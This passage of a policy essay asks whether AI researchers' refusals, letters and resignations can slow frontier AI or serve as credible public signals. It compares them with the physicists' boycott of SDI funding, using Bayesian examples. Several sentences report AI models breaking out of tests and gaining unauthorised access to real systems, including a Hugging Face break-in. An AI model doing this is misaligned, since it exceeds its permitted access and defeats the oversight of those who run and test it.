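A better version of his argument is that a lead gives defenders time. Chinese labs usually publish their weights, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model becomes available to anyone once a Chinese lab catches up. Until then, software companies can repair the flaws that the American model finds. A refusal that halved the gap would leave them three and a half months instead of seven. They would lose no time if Chinese labs slowed as much as the leaders, but counting on that means relying on an estimate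 that nobody has tested in a real slowdown.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* treats the same rivalry as a reason to coordinate. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing together, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories disagree about the next step. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

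People who want an agreement with China first have a good reason to oppose a long refusal by Americans alone, because Washington could use the American lead in negotiations. But that argument is weak against a short refusal. If 30% of staff refused for six months, the American lead of about seven months would shrink by less than one month. The talks, which have so far produced a warning channel, are also unlikely to produce a joint slowdown before AI systems can do much more of the researchers' work.

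## Could a refusal matter as a public signal even if it slowed nothing?

A refusal too small to delay any model could still change what outsiders believe about AI. Voters and legislators cannot inspect a frontier lab's research, and they have reason to doubt the lab's public warnings, because calling a product dangerous can also make it sound impressive. They learn more when the people who build the models give up money or a career over the danger. Economists call such an act a costly signal, which observers believe because someone who did not mean it would not make the sacrifice.

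### How far one act can move a belief

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a grave danger. She assumes that researchers inside the labs are worried if the danger is grave and calm if it isn't, and that a given researcher has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if worried and a 2% chance if calm. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be grave in 200, and the researcher would resign in 20 of those. The researcher would also resign in 16 of the other 800. If she hears that the researcher has resigned, the chance that the danger is grave is therefore 20 out of 36, or about 56%.

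Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. People seldom give up a job over a danger they don't believe in, but they may well sign a letter about it, because they give up little by signing and the request sounds sensible.

| Act | Worried researchers who would do it | Calm researchers who would do it | Legislator's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter | 60% | 50% | 23% |
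| Gives up a month's pay | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Resigns in protest | 10% | 2% | 56% |

Researchers can also be sincere but wrong. Suppose that 80% of them would worry if the danger were grave, and 30% would worry even if it were not. The same resignation then raises the legislator's belief only to 32%. A resignation is good evidence of what one researcher thinks, but the legislator still has to decide how well researchers judge the danger.

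### The physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

The closest precedent is a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics called Star Wars. In the spring of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting pledges not to seek or accept SDI money. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By the organisers' count, signers were a majority in 59 physics departments. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) had reported majorities at 12 universities in October 1985. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, Physics Today reported.

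SDI's university division received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund a tenth of them, an official said in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The division could have lost most of those applicants and still spent its budget. The signatories included 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments, but SDI needed engineers at least as much. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. Lisbeth Gronlund, who helped write the Cornell pledge, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

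The programme's chief scientist said that most of the signatories worked in fields unrelated to SDI. If he was right, they were giving up money they would never have sought. The pledge also spread mainly among scientists who risked little by signing. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had little control over who funded their work, and a pledge might have meant promising to resign, so they circulated a letter of concern to Congress instead.

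Signing still carried some risk. A representative of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, claimed that the Pentagon controlled 73% of all federal research and development money. Donald Hicks, who became a senior Pentagon official, told senators in July 1985 that he had little interest in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims. A physicist who signed could therefore have lost grants unrelated to missile defence.

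Congress learned more about physicists' overall views from an ordinary survey than from the pledge. In early 1986 a polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to SDI. Respondents considered the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But they favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, which the pledge's signatories refused to do, by 77% to 21%.

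The pledge gave the press a simple story about experts turning down money, and its supporters supplied memorable lines, such as Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow's description of SDI as "dumb, destabilizing and damned dangerous." Few scientists defended the programme as publicly, and a group formed to support it had about 90 members by the spring of 1986. But public opinion changed very little. In January 1985, before the pledge began, 62% of Americans told pollsters that such a system could work. In November 58% still did, a change small enough to be chance.

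The effect on Congress is harder to trace. John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois pledge, claimed that the campaign had convinced many members (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*), but he was judging his own work. Members also had other scientific advice, including a 1987 American Physical Society report on laser and particle-beam weapons that cast doubt on several of SDI's basic assumptions (Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*). Even before anybody refused money, scientists' lobbyists had helped persuade Congress in 1983 and 1984 to limit tests of anti-satellite weapons, although the administration still tested one against a satellite in September 1985. SDI continued despite the boycott, and *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes a programme that never produced a working weapon but greatly expanded missile defence research.

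### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, only asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI, so that society would have "the option to buy time." The employees gave up less than the physicists did, because they promised nothing about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

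The companies' support made signing even less risky, and some employees may have signed because their bosses had. In endorsements that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI said that the world would at some point need to pace AI if development accelerated too much, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition, which its chief executive and several co-founders had signed.

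Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, counted the signatures by company on the day of publication and divided them by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He found 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9%). The employee counts include non-research staff, so the share of researchers who signed must have been higher. Anthropic, whose managers supported the letter most visibly, also had the highest share of signatories. It may employ more worried people, or its employees may have followed their managers.

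The letter was more useful to the signatories themselves. A worried researcher may not know whether anyone at a rival lab agrees with her, and she can find out from a list of more than a thousand names. She also learns that the other signatories know they are not alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave this shared knowledge as a reason for signing, and people need it before they will join a conditional pledge to stop work.

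The talks between Washington and Beijing resemble the international effort that the signatories wanted, but they have produced no tools for slowing development.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his announcement on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." Outsiders could see that leaving cost him money, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's share prospectus implies that awards average slightly over $2 million a year per employee, so six months of awards would be worth about $1 million, though his own may have been worth much more or much less.

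Coxon also had one less motive to exaggerate because he left without Anthropic shares. Sceptics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned shares in OpenAI, so a sceptic could say he had a stake in the industry. In November he pledged to donate his equity, Zvi reports.

According to Alberto, the announcement was Coxon's first post on X and soon had 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes. Views include people who scrolled past without reading, and one like for every 200 views suggests that most readers did not respond. Even so, very few statements about AI safety can have reached so many people, and Coxon had no existing audience.

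Two Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Their support makes Coxon's account of what staff believe hard to dismiss as one man's opinion, but it does not show that those beliefs are correct. Hubinger also said that current models posed relatively little risk and that his concern was about future systems, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

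Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that lets people shut down an AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which most of Solender's sources thought had a decent chance. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning."

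The leaders who decide what Congress votes on did much less. The House had only four days left in session before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats described AI regulation as work for 2027, if they won a majority. One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This member still supported a select committee, mainly to avoid assigning staff to learn the subject. The resignation got attention, but the bills that benefited first were those members had already written or planned.

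### Changes in company policy

Researchers who stayed in their jobs have had some success influencing their employers. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company recently supported an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

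An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but bases its policies on how quickly the technology is advancing. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence on policy, just as the company has a reason to deny it. Some people outside the company think the influence is real. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, and one OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers.

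OpenAI gave up little in these concessions. It expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing, so $25 million is a small sum. A company that thinks regulation is coming may also prefer to help write it. None of the changes slowed model development.

### Separating the signals from the incidents

The researchers spoke out during a summer when AI systems were already frightening people. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in shortly before the July letter. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). These incidents gave the public, Congress and the companies reasons to worry apart from anything the researchers said.

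The incidents probably explain most of the pauses in training that followed, since a company whose models have just broken out of a test has an obvious reason to stop and investigate. Nolan writes that the companies acted partly in response to employees' concerns, but the signatories of the letter had not asked for a pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model considerably more powerful than Astra.

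The effect on Congress is clearer because of the timing. Members had known about the Hugging Face break-in for about seven weeks when Coxon resigned, but the burst of proposals came in the three days after his post. He was very likely the immediate cause of that burst, though his warning might have drawn a weaker response in a quieter year. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned both events when she demanded action, saying that researchers were resigning and that AI models were "breaking out of their labs." Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for his bill.

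Mowshowitz says the break-in and the July letter influenced him in different ways. Until the break-in, he thought it was too early to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might have to halt to solve serious problems with its models. The letter affected his hope that people in the industry could cooperate. He is one commentator, and he follows AI far more closely than most voters do, but the distinction is reasonable, because a break-in is direct evidence of what AI systems do, while a letter or resignation is evidence of what the people who build them think.

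The effects on company policy are the hardest to separate from other pressures. Curi's sources point out that executives were adapting to political backlash and closer scrutiny while their staff were pressing them. Brockman's cancelled donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had specifically criticised the group it was meant for. Estimating their influence on support for the state bills would require a comparison with a lab that had similar incidents but whose staff kept quiet.

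### How a signal can fade or backfire

Resignations become less informative as they become common. Several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, and Nolan describes such exits as "not uncommon." A second resignation gives the legislator in the example little new information, because she already knows that some researchers are worried. If she treated it as fresh evidence as strong as the first, her belief would rise too far, from 56% to 86%. Three hundred people leaving together would be new information, because it would show how common the worry is. Alberto adds that reporters tend to follow people who move between companies and ignore those who quietly leave the industry, so some of the most sincere refusals never become public signals.

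Employers can also try to discredit the people who refuse. SDI officials said the physicists came from the wrong fields and that few engineers had signed. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October of a breach of trust but kept the evidence private. Even a false accusation can weaken the signal if observers cannot check it. Coxon was harder to discredit than most because he resigned by choice and colleagues still at the company supported him.

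People who leave lose access to inside information. Coxon could describe how models behaved in September 2026, but his knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models becomes more outdated with each new one. Staff who remain can correct a misleading public statement, and the changes at OpenAI that Curi describes came from people who still worked there. People who strike publicly keep this advantage if they return to work.

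Researchers who stay at work also affect what the public believes. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that at least 100 researchers would quit within a year if the danger were grave, and a 5% chance if it were not. If a year passes and they have not quit, her estimate of the probability that the danger is grave falls from 20% to about 12%. SDI officials reasoned similarly when they treated scientists who took the programme's money as its supporters, a practice that Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, criticised in 1986. The inference is often wrong. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and his colleagues may think they can do more good by staying, a view at the centre of the dispute over stopping alone. An observer who knows this should lower her estimate much less, but many voters will see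 only that people who talk about extinction still work at the company.

### Does the signal need a real threat?

The physicists' pledge and Coxon's resignation both made the news, though neither deprived anyone of labour they needed. SDI had ten times as many proposals as it could fund, and Anthropic could easily continue without one researcher. Outsiders care about what the person refusing gives up, regardless of what the employer loses.

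Scarcity can even weaken the signal. A sought-after researcher who resigns from one lab can usually find a well-paid job at another within weeks, so she loses less by quitting than someone who is easy to replace. Her resignation is more convincing if she also gives up frontier work or gives away her shares. But scarcity also helps her get heard, because reporters and legislators pay more attention to someone who has trained leading models.

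Managers respond instead to the threat of losing people, which is H in the inequality C < p × H. The investor who said companies must embrace regulation to retain talent was describing this fear. If agents or new hires could easily replace those people, managers would lose this reason to listen, although they would still care about bad publicity. If a public refusal visibly failed to delay a model, managers might also conclude that they could ignore the next refusal.

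Whether a refusal matters more as a signal than as lost labour depends on its size. In the worked case, a six-month refusal by 30% of a lab's labour set the lab back by 0.8 months. The signal would add about the same expected delay if it made a year-long pause by all the labs seven percentage points more likely. One resignation from a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers delays it by about three and a half hours over a year. The signal would add more than that if it raised the chance of the pause by more than 0.04 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, but the comparison suggests that a few people who refuse should plan to make their refusal public and credible, while a very large group could do more by withholding its work.

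A research strike sends no public signal if it is concealed, but a public strike risks provoking the officials the strikers hope to persuade. Curi reports that policymakers were already frustrated with AI companies that sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it. If the White House decided that lab staff were an obstacle to American AI, a refusal could make a government-led pause less likely.
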